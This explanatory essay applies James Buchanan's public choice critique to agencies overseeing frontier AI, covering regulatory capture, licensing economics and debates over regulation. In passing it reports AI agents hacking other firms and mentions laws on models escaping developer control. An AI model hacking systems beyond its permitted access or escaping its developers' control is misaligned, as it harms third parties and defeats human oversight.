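# Buchanan's critique of the benevolent regulator, applied to AI safety agencies

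## Buchanan's objection to the benevolent regulator, and who oversees frontier AI

James M. Buchanan (1919–2013) was an American economist who won the 1986 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on how governments make decisions. He helped found public choice, which uses the tools of economics to study politics and assumes that people in public office respond to incentives as people in markets do. Within that field he developed his own programme, constitutional economics, which studies how people choose the rules for making political decisions rather than the decisions they make under those rules.

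Much of this work grew out of Buchanan's complaint about his own profession. He thought economists wrote their advice for a benevolent despot, an imagined ruler who means well and is free to act. They would show that some market worked badly, describe a better result, and leave the government to bring it about. This habit assumes that the officials who take up the advice are altruistic, that they know enough to act well, and that their intervention leaves the rest of social life unchanged.

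Arguments for regulating advanced AI often take the same form. A developer (a company that trains frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) collects the profit from an early release but bears only part of the harm if the model then helps someone break into a hospital's network. Without supervision, the developer will take more risk than suits everyone else, so a public agency should supervise it. Buchanan would have accepted most of this but objected to the last step, which infers from the developer's excessive risk-taking that an agency should step in. Whether he would have been right depends on what the agencies are like and on his exact argument, which is narrower than its reputation suggests.

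### From Wicksell to the Nobel lecture

Buchanan gave much of the credit to Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist who published a study of public finance in 1896. Buchanan found the study in Chicago early in his career and began translating part of it into English. Wicksell proposed that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only if members came close to unanimity. If a bridge is worth more to the public than it costs, there must be some way of dividing the cost that leaves every group better off, so near-unanimity is possible. If nobody can find such a division, that is some evidence that the bridge isn't worth its cost.

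Wicksell asked who votes on a tax and under what rule, while other economists of his time asked what the ideal tax would be. In his *Banquet speech* at the Nobel celebrations, Buchanan (1986) said that Wicksell had tried ninety years earlier, without success, to extend economics to the political process. He also credited Wicksell with noticing that economists contradict themselves by treating individuals as the ultimate source of value and then judging "the economy" or "the polity" by standards that come from somewhere other than individuals.

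In his Nobel lecture, "The Constitution of Economic Policy", Buchanan summarised Wicksell's message as a call for economists to stop advising "as if they were employed by a benevolent despot" and look at the structure within which people make political decisions. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes this summary in the introduction to a collection of Nobel lectures. *Who was James Buchanan?*, a profile by the Swiss bank UBS, quotes a version in which he asks his colleagues to set out some model of the state before they analyse the effects of policies. This request is fairly modest, since it leaves open which model they use.

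### A corrective tax put to the vote

The fullest worked example comes from a paper that Buchanan presented at a conference in West Germany in October 1986. It appeared in an edited volume in 1987, and the *Cato Journal* reprinted it with minor changes in 1988. He had in mind the welfare economists of the mid-twentieth century, whose standard case was the externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal, such as smoke from a factory. The textbook remedy, named after the British economist A. C. Pigou, is a tax on each unit of output equal to the damage that unit does.

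In *Market Failure and Political Failure*, Buchanan (1988) accepted the arithmetic but asked who would pass the tax. Welfare economists had compared real markets with an ideal and presumed that politics would correct any shortfall. But almost every real market falls short of the ideal, so finding a shortfall has no bearing on policy until someone shows that a feasible alternative would do better. Showing that requires an account of how politics works.

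So he supplied one, for a single simple case. A competitive industry makes a good and its production harms bystanders. The constitution lets voters put a tax on each unit. Everyone knows exactly what the tax will do, and everyone votes for their own economic interest. If all citizens suffer equally, buy equal amounts and share the revenue equally, they will all vote for the efficient tax whatever the voting rule. Buchanan then dropped the equality. He divided the public into three groups of the same size: people who buy the good, people who suffer from its production, and people who do neither. A majority decides, and the members of the winning coalition share the revenue. When the efficient tax is lower than the tax that raises the most money, the groups rank the options like this:

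| Group | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers | No tax | Efficient tax | Revenue-maximising tax | Prohibitive tax |
| Sufferers | Prohibitive tax | Revenue-maximising tax | Efficient tax | No tax |
| Unaffected | Revenue-maximising tax | Efficient tax | No tax and prohibitive tax, tied | |

The revenue-maximising tax beats each alternative by two groups to one. The sufferers join the unaffected in opposing no tax and the efficient tax, and the buyers join the unaffected in opposing a prohibitive tax. If the efficient tax is instead higher than the revenue-maximising tax, buyers and sufferers each swap their second and third choices, but the revenue-maximising tax still wins. The unaffected decide the outcome, and they have no stake in the industry and care only about the revenue.

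A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the good costs $20 to make, and buyers demand 100 units minus one unit for every dollar of the price. Without a tax, output is 80 units. A tax of *t* dollars per unit cuts output to 80 − *t* and raises *t*(80 − *t*) dollars. Revenue peaks at *t* = 40, so the majority picks a $40 tax and output falls to 40 units.

- Suppose each unit does $10 of damage. The efficient output is then 70. The loss to society is half the square of the distance from it, because each extra unit is worth a dollar less to buyers than the one before. With no tax the loss is $50. With the majority's tax it is $450.
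- Suppose each unit does $60 of damage. The efficient output is 20, the loss with no tax is $1,800, and the loss with the majority's tax is $200.

So the same voters under the same rule make things nine times worse in one case and nine times better in the other. Buchanan noted both possibilities and called politics in the second kind of case "at least directionally corrective".

In principle, the gains are large enough for the sufferers to pay the buyers to consent, as Wicksell might have hoped, but Buchanan found a problem at each step. Giving the buyers all the tax revenue still leaves them worse off, so they need a further payment. The payments also have to match how much each person buys, but if buyers realise that they will get back whatever they pay in tax, the tax stops changing what they buy. The unaffected group, seeing other people receive money, will want some too.

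The model is very stylised, with one tax, a simple majority and purely selfish votes, so it can't be used to predict what any real agency will do. Buchanan claimed that the efficient tax never wins, whatever the relative sizes of the groups. If buyers alone form a majority, the result is no tax, and if sufferers alone do, the result is a prohibitive one. He showed that knowing a market fails is not enough to tell whether handing the problem to politics will make it smaller or larger.

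### The three assumptions

The list of three assumptions combines and paraphrases points that Buchanan made in several works. Some items follow his texts more closely than others.

Buchanan most often attacked the benevolence assumption, which holds that officials are altruistic. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of Brennan and Buchanan's 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*, suggests that analysts hold this assumption mainly because it is convenient. The analyst judges a social outcome to be bad and concludes that "society" must act. Since society can't literally act, the analyst treats the government as its agent and quietly presumes that it will do what the analysis recommends. An economist might reply that identifying good policies is useful in itself, whoever carries them out. Brennan and Buchanan granted that this might be so, and compared the exercise to imagining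 undiscovered reserves of energy.

The assumption can fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of the industry it regulates. Capture can involve corruption, but an official who hears from the industry every day and hardly ever from the public may also sincerely come to share the industry's view.

Buchanan questioned the assumption that **officials know enough to act well**. In the 1988 paper he argued that an economist can define an efficient outcome only by presupposing independent knowledge of what people want and how firms turn resources into goods. For example, someone might claim that labour is being wasted because it earns more in one town than in another. That claim requires the workers to be alike. If the test of being alike is equal pay, the difference in pay can't show waste. If the test is something else, the economist needs a source other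 than the market to know whether the workers are alike. Buchanan attacked the same presumption in his Nobel lecture. In a passage reprinted in *Quotation of the Day 1951* (2017), on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, he criticised economists who act as social engineers, recommending reforms without waiting for people to reveal their preferences through politics.

These passages are about the adviser's knowledge of what is valuable. An AI agency needs that, but it also needs technical knowledge, such as what a new model can do and how it behaves when nobody is watching. Applying the competence assumption to AI therefore stretches Buchanan's point. The broader claim that governments lack the knowledge to steer complex systems is more Friedrich Hayek's than Buchanan's. According to the Mercatus Center, Hayek accused economists of a "pretense of knowledge" in his own Nobel lecture.

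The tax example shows that an intervention can change more of social life than its target. The tax was meant to change only one industry's output, but it also raised revenue, which gave a large group of people with no previous interest in the industry an interest in the tax. An adviser who works out the right tax while holding everybody's political behaviour fixed has left out a change that the tax itself causes. Public choice economists call a related kind of behaviour rent seeking, which means spending effort to gain income through political favour instead of production. For example, a firm is rent seeking when it puts its best people to work on winning an exemption instead of improving the product.

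Buchanan's example is about side effects inside politics. Companies moving abroad and rival governments reacting fall under the same assumption, but including them extends what he wrote.

The assumptions can fail separately. In the 1988 model, everyone has full information and the tax still comes out wrong. An agency with entirely good motives could also get it wrong if it didn't understand what it was regulating. Better pay for technical staff might improve competence, but it would do nothing about everyone wanting a share of the money.

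### The same model of motives for officials and companies

Buchanan's attack on the assumption of benevolence rests on a methodological principle, usually called behavioural symmetry, that one must use the same model of human motives for officials as for private actors. Brennan and Buchanan defended it as ordinary experimental control. Suppose you want to know whether a market or a government agency handles some problem better. If you assume selfish people in the market and public-spirited people in the agency, the agency may well look better, but you can't tell whether the institution or the assumption explains the result. You therefore need to assume the same motives in both cases and vary only the rules.

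The symmetry principle allows a safety researcher to behave differently after she moves from an AI developer to an AI agency, provided the explanation is a change in how each choice affects her. At the developer, delaying a launch might lose her part of a bonus and the goodwill of colleagues. At the agency, a delay may have no consequences for her, while a disaster after she signed off could end her career, so she may well become more cautious. The principle rules out assuming from the start that changing jobs made her a better person. In his Nobel lecture, as quoted by the Mercatus Center, Buchanan said that people pursue the same kinds of interests in markets and politics, but under different conditions.

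An analyst can use symmetry without assuming that anyone is selfish. Brennan and Buchanan were explicit that it permits quite different models of motives, as long as the analyst uses the same model throughout. It therefore applies to critics of regulation as much as to its supporters. Someone who trusts a developer's engineers to care about safety should give a reason for not trusting an agency's engineers to do the same.

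The obvious objection is that institutions change what people want. Someone who takes an oath, or joins a service with a strong tradition, may come to see herself as a guardian of the public. Brennan and Buchanan knew of a literature along these lines but set it aside, admitting that this limited whom they could talk to. They put the burden of proof on anyone who says that motives depend on the institution. That seems fair as a starting point, but evidence about real officials could meet that burden.

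### Choosing rules and choosing within them

Buchanan thought economists should work on the rules of politics, since advising a benevolent despot was pointless. Econlib's *James M. Buchanan*, an encyclopedia entry, compares choosing those rules and making decisions under them to setting the rules of a game and playing it. A legislature plays the game when it passes this year's budget, whereas the United States was working on the rules when it debated in the early 1980s whether its constitution should require balanced budgets.

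Buchanan expected better results when people choose general rules. In the tax example, each voter can see which group he is in and votes accordingly. If people are instead choosing one procedure for all such taxes, on dozens of industries over many years, a man who is unaffected by the first industry may buy from the second and live downwind of the third. Since he can't predict how each tax will affect him, it is in his own interest to choose a procedure that works well overall. Buchanan's argument relies on this uncertainty and doesn't require anyone to become less selfish.

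This is also where the argument is most open to objection. A company that trains frontier models already knows that any rule about them will apply to it, and will bargain over the rule as hard as it would over a single decision. The kind of uncertainty Buchanan wanted is easier to achieve when the rules are very general.

A rule that stops a self-interested official from doing harm may also stop a far-sighted one from doing good. Brennan and Buchanan conceded this about the balanced-budget amendment, but they thought that, on balance, rules should be written with fairly bad officials in mind.

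### What Buchanan did not claim

In a passage of his Nobel lecture reprinted by Cafe Hayek (2017), Buchanan denied imputing "evil or malicious motives to political actors", though readers often take public choice to say that officials are crooks. He said the theory needs to assume only that people value their own economic interest and want more of it, other things equal. He counted social position as part of economic interest, along with income and wealth. Economic interest does not have to be their strongest motive, and he allowed that overzealous users of the theory had given critics some excuse for thinking otherwise. Brennan and Buchanan likewise wrote that private interest need not be the only motive for human action, or even the main one.

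The premise that officials care somewhat about their careers is weak, which makes it hard to refute, but it isn't enough to show that an AI agency will serve the industry, or itself. That conclusion also depends on what advances an official's career and how much the official cares about other things.

Buchanan still thought government had a role. His co-author Brennan (2015) recalled how often he used the phrase "politics as exchange". Buchanan agreed that politics could be coercive but, unlike many libertarians, denied that all government action is coercive by nature. He thought economists should look for political agreements that would leave everyone better off. The 1988 paper ends by criticizing both the welfare economists who saw only market failure and those of his own colleagues who believed that markets work and politics fails. He wrote that both fail when measured against an ideal,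 so the remaining task is to compare particular institutions as they are.

### The bodies that oversee frontier AI

In this report, an AI agency is any public body that tests, supervises or could restrict frontier AI, whether or not it has legal powers. As of December 2026, only a few can compel a developer to do anything.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. As Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.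 Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and noted that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

Two American states can also compel developers to follow safety rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires a licence to release a model. A federal executive order of December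 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains, the order does not itself override them.

The other bodies work by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. It depends on developers for access and has no statutory power to demand a model or block a release. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes that it was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's page about the center lists its remit as voluntary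 agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards. It signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second voluntary channel. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models' cyber capabilities are strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises mandatory licensing. Critics think the practice has gone beyond the order's text. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto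 Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only".

The Super Intelligence Force sits above these. President Trump announced this federal task force in October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader. It coordinates federal policy on AI and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, Stan (2026) wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force plans a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents, and its leaders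 have warned companies that they will not tolerate late reports. It is also to follow up on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September.

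## The case that AI regulators will serve themselves and the industry

Most bodies that oversee frontier AI can't block a model's release, so critics who draw on public choice argue mainly about what would happen if governments gave these bodies that power. They expect bad results even if the first officials are sincere. Their arguments rely on mechanisms that economists worked out in the 1970s and early 1980s for industries like oil, trucking and air travel.

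### How an industry acquires its regulator

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler asked why American oil refiners had sought import quotas from the government instead of cash. He wrote that the quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while a payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. He answered that refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer to refining. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to use the state to control entry.

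An industry may also want help against substitutes. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station. If it served two or more, and so competed with the railways, the limit was 7,000 pounds.

Voters put up with such rules because the gains go to a few firms and the costs are spread over many people. Suppose a licensing rule brings each of ten AI developers $100 million a year and costs each of 100 million users $15 a year. Society loses a net $500 million a year, but understanding the rule would take a user more time than $15 is worth, while each developer gains enough to hire many lobbyists. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson, an economist who studied why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to the commissioners of a captured agency, because they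 would behave differently only if their careers stopped depending on how well they served the industry.

AI developers also have knowledge that officials need. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies will struggle to hire specialists, and that even good specialists won't know how companies use their systems in practice. Officials will therefore turn to the largest companies for advice, and those companies will recommend their own internal procedures as "best practices" that smaller rivals find hard to copy.

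Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, legislators rushed through a bill to head it off, and industry lobbyists helped soften the wording. Large companies could also afford to comply more easily than small ones. But Dickinson, who would rather leave new technologies to the courts and general law, concedes that the Act expanded users' rights. The Act fits Stigler's theory only partly, because the industry was weakening a law it couldn't avoid rather than seeking one.

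Stigler found that American states were less likely to license occupations that work mainly for businesses, because businesses have a reason to fight a rule that makes labour scarce. His statistics were weak, as he admitted, but his reasoning further complicates the case about AI regulators. Banks and software companies that buy a lot of AI would lose from a rule that made models scarce, and they can lobby against it.

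Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, makes the more defensible claim that a rule can weaken competition even if it improves health or safety on balance, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises it. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make American banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market. An AI safety rule could have the same side effect and still be worth having.

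### What officials gain from growth and from caution

Stigler wrote mostly about what industries want. In his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, asked what officials want. His list of their aims, which Dickinson quotes, includes salary, reputation, power and patronage. Niskanen argued that most of these grow with an agency's budget, so the agency's head will try to increase the budget. The legislature can't easily refuse, because it can't buy the agency's services elsewhere and only the agency knows what the work costs.

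For example, suppose evaluating a model costs $10 million. The first evaluation each year is worth $20 million to the public, and each one after that is worth $1 million less. The legislature should buy ten, which together are worth $155 million and cost $100 million. But an agency that hides its costs and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can sell twenty, worth $210 million, for $200 million. The public's gain shrinks from $55 million to $10 million, and the agency is twice the size.

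But an agency that wants a bigger budget may not get one. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) opposes a central AI regulator on public choice grounds, yet one of his practical objections is that Congress would probably underfund it. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has lacked the money to properly enforce export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support the controls.

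Officials, like the safety researcher in the earlier example who moves to an agency, can also protect themselves by being cautious. They risk their careers when they approve a model that then does harm, but hardly anyone blames them for a refusal. If an official turns down a model that would have sped up medical research, the patients who would have benefited never learn of it. Dickinson argues from the example of drug approval that this asymmetry leads regulators to demand more than the law requires.

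An official's interest can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose a release would bring society $1 billion in benefits and has one chance in a hundred of causing $10 billion in damage. On average the public gains $900 million. The official receives none of the benefit and has one chance in a hundred of losing her career, so she refuses to approve the release.

But a regulator can lose her career only once, so fear of blame gives her no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one. An agency that worried only about blame might therefore be too strict about embarrassing chatbot outputs and too lax about a small chance of catastrophe.

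Capture should make an agency too lenient with companies, but fear of blame should make it too strict, so a critic who uses both mechanisms can explain anything the agency does. The case is more informative if it predicts a particular pattern, such as strictness towards newcomers and leniency towards established companies. One of Buchanan's own arguments shows why established companies might want that pattern.

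### A licence to train large models

In the early 1970s most economists recommended taxing pollution, but governments usually limited it directly. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered an explanation in 1975. Yohe's *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* summarises their argument that regulated businesses prefer limits and have the means to press that preference on politicians. They prefer limits because limiting everyone's output raises the price, as a cartel would, and the government enforces the limit.

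The same reasoning applies to a licence for training large models. Suppose the market for access to frontier models has the same numbers as the earlier tax example. Customers buy 80 units at $20 each, which covers developers' costs and a normal return on their capital, and each $1 price increase cuts sales by one unit. An agency decides, on safety grounds, that output should fall to 60. It can charge a tax or issue training licences that together allow only 60 units.

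| Policy | Price | Output | Developers' extra profit | Public revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | $20 | 80 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax of $20 a unit | $40 | 60 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Free licences for 60 units | $40 | 60 | $1,200 | $0 |
| Auctioned licences for 60 units | $40 | 60 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Free licences for 40 units | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $0 |

Customers pay $40 a unit and output falls by the same amount whether the agency uses a tax or issues licences for 60 units. The extra $20 a unit goes to the public under the tax, but developers keep it if the licences are free. At first the tax is even worse for developers than the table shows, because companies that have already built data centres keep supplying at a loss until some of them leave.

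The companies that already hold licences then have reason to ask for a stricter agency, since their profit peaks when output falls to 40 units, well below the safe level. They also need the agency to turn newcomers away, because any new company that gets licences would take part of the profit.

A legislature could avoid much of this by auctioning the licences. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) shows that eight types of policy, including taxes, regulations and permits, can be equally efficient while distributing the gains and losses differently. Developers would lobby against an auction. *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (Main and Baird, 1976) identifies an error in Buchanan and Tullock's comparison of two people consuming the same good, but their argument about companies doesn't depend on that comparison.

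Whether the argument fits AI depends on what the licence restricts. The table applies if a licence limits how much developers can train or how many developers there are, which none of the laws described earlier does. A rule that only requires tests and paperwork raises costs, which helps large companies if every company pays about the same amount. A $20 million evaluation would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it would bankrupt a company with $20 million. The law can exempt cheaper models, but Ball points out that a fixed threshold will cover more companies, including smaller ones, as the technology advances.

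Prices also rise only if customers have no alternative, so licensed developers will want to keep out any foreign models that customers could switch to. Dickinson cites OpenAI's March 2025 recommendation that the US government ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

A limit might be the right policy even if developers would profit from it. Yohe pointed to research showing that economists' general preference for taxes isn't always justified when regulators are uncertain. A tax sets the price of a risky activity and lets companies decide how much of it to do. If slightly too much of that activity could be catastrophic, fixing the quantity is safer.

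### Sincere campaigners and companies that gain

Few people would support a law that openly handed $1,200 to developers. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how laws with the same effect pass anyway. His title refers to American laws against selling alcohol, some of which applied only on Sundays. As the Independent Institute explains, Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was evil, and bootleggers supported them because they earned more when legal sellers had to close. The bootleggers could stay quiet because the Baptists gave the respectable reasons.

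Yandle, who had worked as a government economist, concluded that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition and technological change. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he wrote that a carefully designed rule can do this while citizens believe it serves only the public.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI. It casts safety campaigners as the Baptists and the largest developers as the bootleggers, though it says many of the campaigners are undoubtedly sincere. Developers might want regulation because they may expect harsher rules later if they don't help write the present ones, and because they face stiff competition. R Street says that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that five or six companies have traded the technical lead.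 Rules that are expensive to follow would give the leaders some relief from this competition.

This establishes a motive, but R Street names no developer that backed a burdensome rule to hurt its rivals. Ball, who shares much of R Street's outlook, writes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly that industry influence would leave rules absent, weak or lopsided. On that view, the companies cast as bootleggers would prefer to have no law.

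Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and reviews proposals for reducing the danger. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Because the gain must be unjust, his charge is harder to prove than R Street's. If a testing rule prevents serious attacks but costs small companies proportionally more, the advantage it gives large developers isn't obviously unjust. A critic would need to show that a rule less favourable to large developers could have prevented the same attacks.

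### The airline precedent

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Stigler reported that it had not allowed a single new trunk line (an airline on the main long-distance routes) since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, which had a different regulator, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though they carried far more freight. By the time Stigler wrote, hopeful truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

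Congress removed the airline controls in 1978 and closed the board a few years later. Yandle noted in 1983 that some airline executives wanted protection from the uncertainties of a market without uniform fares, which supports Stigler's view that the controls had benefited the airlines.

An agency that licensed the training of frontier models would have the same power to refuse applicants as the Civil Aeronautics Board, and it would also regulate a handful of large companies whose employees its staff knew well. But the board's main job was to manage competition, so keeping new airlines out was close to its official purpose, and from 1958 a separate agency handled air safety. An AI agency with a safety remit would have to justify each refusal by pointing to a danger, and rejected applicants could challenge that justification in court. Its limits would also be easier to evade, because customers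 can download a foreign model, whereas passengers could not fly from New York to Chicago on an unlicensed airline. The board's record is therefore good evidence of how officials use control over entry, but weaker evidence of how they would carry out a duty to test products.

### Pressure from other professions

Stigler noted in passing that regulation lets powerful outsiders into an industry's affairs. Ball made this point central to his case in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024. He used SB 1047 as his template, a California bill that would have created a Frontier Model Division and made developers certify to it that their largest models were safe. Ball said his argument applied to any agency that regulates models instead of what people do with them.

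He asks the reader to imagine working at the Division. If AI causes a major attack, the FBI and the state attorney general will take charge. If it doesn't, the Division has little to do except file certificates, but its staff still want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start using AI to teach their children at home, enrolment at state schools falls, and the teachers' unions, which are very powerful in California, treat this as an emergency.

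The Division has no authority over education, but it oversees the models the parents are using. Legislators who control its budget ask it to look into the matter. Staff reread the developer's certificate and decide that its safety assurances aren't quite reasonable. They send a stern letter, perhaps followed by a subpoena and a lawsuit. The legislature rewards the Division with more staff and wider powers.

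The bill's details would have made this easier. It covered a new model only if training cost at least $100 million, but it set no minimum cost for fine-tuned versions, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. The Division could set the computing threshold for those versions itself, and Ball saw nothing to stop it from choosing one low enough to cover AI tools for schools or law firms.

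This story is appealing partly because no official in it has to be dishonest. But it is hypothetical, and every step in it has to happen. A judge could throw out the lawsuit, for example. Legislators dropped the Division from SB 1047 before passing the bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, so nobody will find out how the Division would have behaved.

One of Ball's readers raised a harder problem. If no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will write a new law in a panic, and it may well be broader than the one Ball feared and subject to the same pressures.

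Ball partly concedes the point in his 2025 paper, saying these pressures are likely whatever approach governments take to AI. He still thinks a central agency makes them worse, because it gives doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies one place to go when they want to slow AI down. It also lets legislators pass a political conflict between consumers and professions to a supposedly technical body. One rule he fears would require a licensed professional to check AI work in their field. However, his example comes from a Nevada Senate bill, so professions can seek such protection from a legislature without an AI agency.

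Ball accepts that societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of frontier AI, but he objects to giving one public body a monopoly on the job. He would have competing private bodies do it under government supervision.

### Governments' own ambitions

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that governments are worse placed than companies to reduce the most serious risks. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it. They have strong reasons to seek military advantage and to protect organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions. He therefore expects regulation to hold back useful civilian AI while armed forces pursue dangerous uses.

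He also wrongly predicted that no government would consider rules about misalignment, the risk that AI systems act on their own against human interests. California's SB 53, signed the following year, covers the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

His main precedent is nuclear technology. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while racing each other to build weapons. He says the result is a nuclear power industry that is worse than stagnant and a nuclear-armed state on at least one side of every major geopolitical flashpoint.

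Both AI and nuclear technology have civilian and military uses, and officials would be blamed for an accident with either. But the stagnation of nuclear power gives little support to Stigler's theory that industries capture their regulators, since an industry that had done so would hardly have chosen to stagnate. Officials' fear of blame explains the stagnation better, along with high construction costs and, in the United States, cheap natural gas. The nuclear arms race doesn't show that civilian regulation did harm either, because governments would have wanted the weapons anyway. Governments also built those weapons in their own programmes, whereas much military AI comes from private companies, so limits on how those companies train models would restrict military AI too, unless the law exempted it.

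Tabarrok's other precedent is closer to the situation of AI safety campaigners. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He argues that the law now obstructs clean energy, because oil and gas projects have exemptions that wind and solar farms lack. The paperwork also burdens small companies more than it does Shell. He thinks licences for AI models would have similar effects.

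The post drew sharp replies on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. A commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone would distrust governments for looking no further than the next election but trust companies that look no further than the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that asset prices reflect expectations about the distant future. For example, a farmer about to retire doesn't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's sale price.

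That works for soil because the damage stays on the farm. A developer's share price reflects harm to other people only if the company expects to pay for it, and nobody would collect damages after human extinction. Cousin_it also replied that if elected officials followed only self-interest, democracy would be pointless. Another commenter, Seth Herd, said that officials have children and grandchildren. Herd added that few officials had yet understood the argument that AI could end humanity, so their past indifference was a poor guide to how they would act once they did.

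Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, complained that Tabarrok was telling campaigners what they already knew. They agreed that regulation often misfires, but thought that a world without it was in even more danger. He compared their position to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wasn't persuaded that campaigners had thought the problem through, because he had seen very little writing by them about how capture might increase the risk. He also distrusted the form of the argument. He suggested that people who believe the world is probably doomed should hope they are wrong, and should avoid drastic actions that could make things worse if they are.

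Much of their disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is without regulation. Someone who puts the chance at 80% can accept a serious risk of regulatory capture. For someone who puts it at 10%, strong regulation might add more danger than it removes, by concentrating power in governments or by handing technical safety work to people who are worse at it.

Kokotajlo chose which rules to support with regulatory capture in mind. He thought the policies then in favour, which combined evaluations with safety measures, were at high risk of capture, and said his disillusionment about this was part of why he had left OpenAI. At a minimum, he wanted developers to report publicly what their internal systems could do. He also liked the idea of a general pause, partly because a simple rule is harder to capture than a complicated one.

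## The case that an AI agency can serve the public

Kokotajlo judged rules partly by how easily companies could capture them, which makes sense only if some rules and agencies resist capture better than others. The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss have gathered evidence that some do. They accept that industries try to shape regulation in their favor, but object to critics who assume the industry succeeded and then treat abolition as the only remedy.

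### What a charge of capture has to show

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest was, in terms specific enough to dispute. They then need to show that policy moved away from it, that the industry intended the shift, and that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

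Stigler proposed a looser test. He thought one could infer a law's true purpose by looking at who gained from it. But every regulation redistributes money, so, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, anyone who looks for winners will find some. If the largest AI developers gained market share after a new testing law, they might have lobbied for that result, or the tests might have driven some dangerous products off the market.

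Several famous cases of capture look weaker by the stricter standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come round to the railways' view as it got older. His letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Posner (1974) noted in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that later changes to the law, such as giving the commission power to set maximum rates, were if anything less favourable to the railways. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they question the evidence that the airlines' own actions caused the board's policies.

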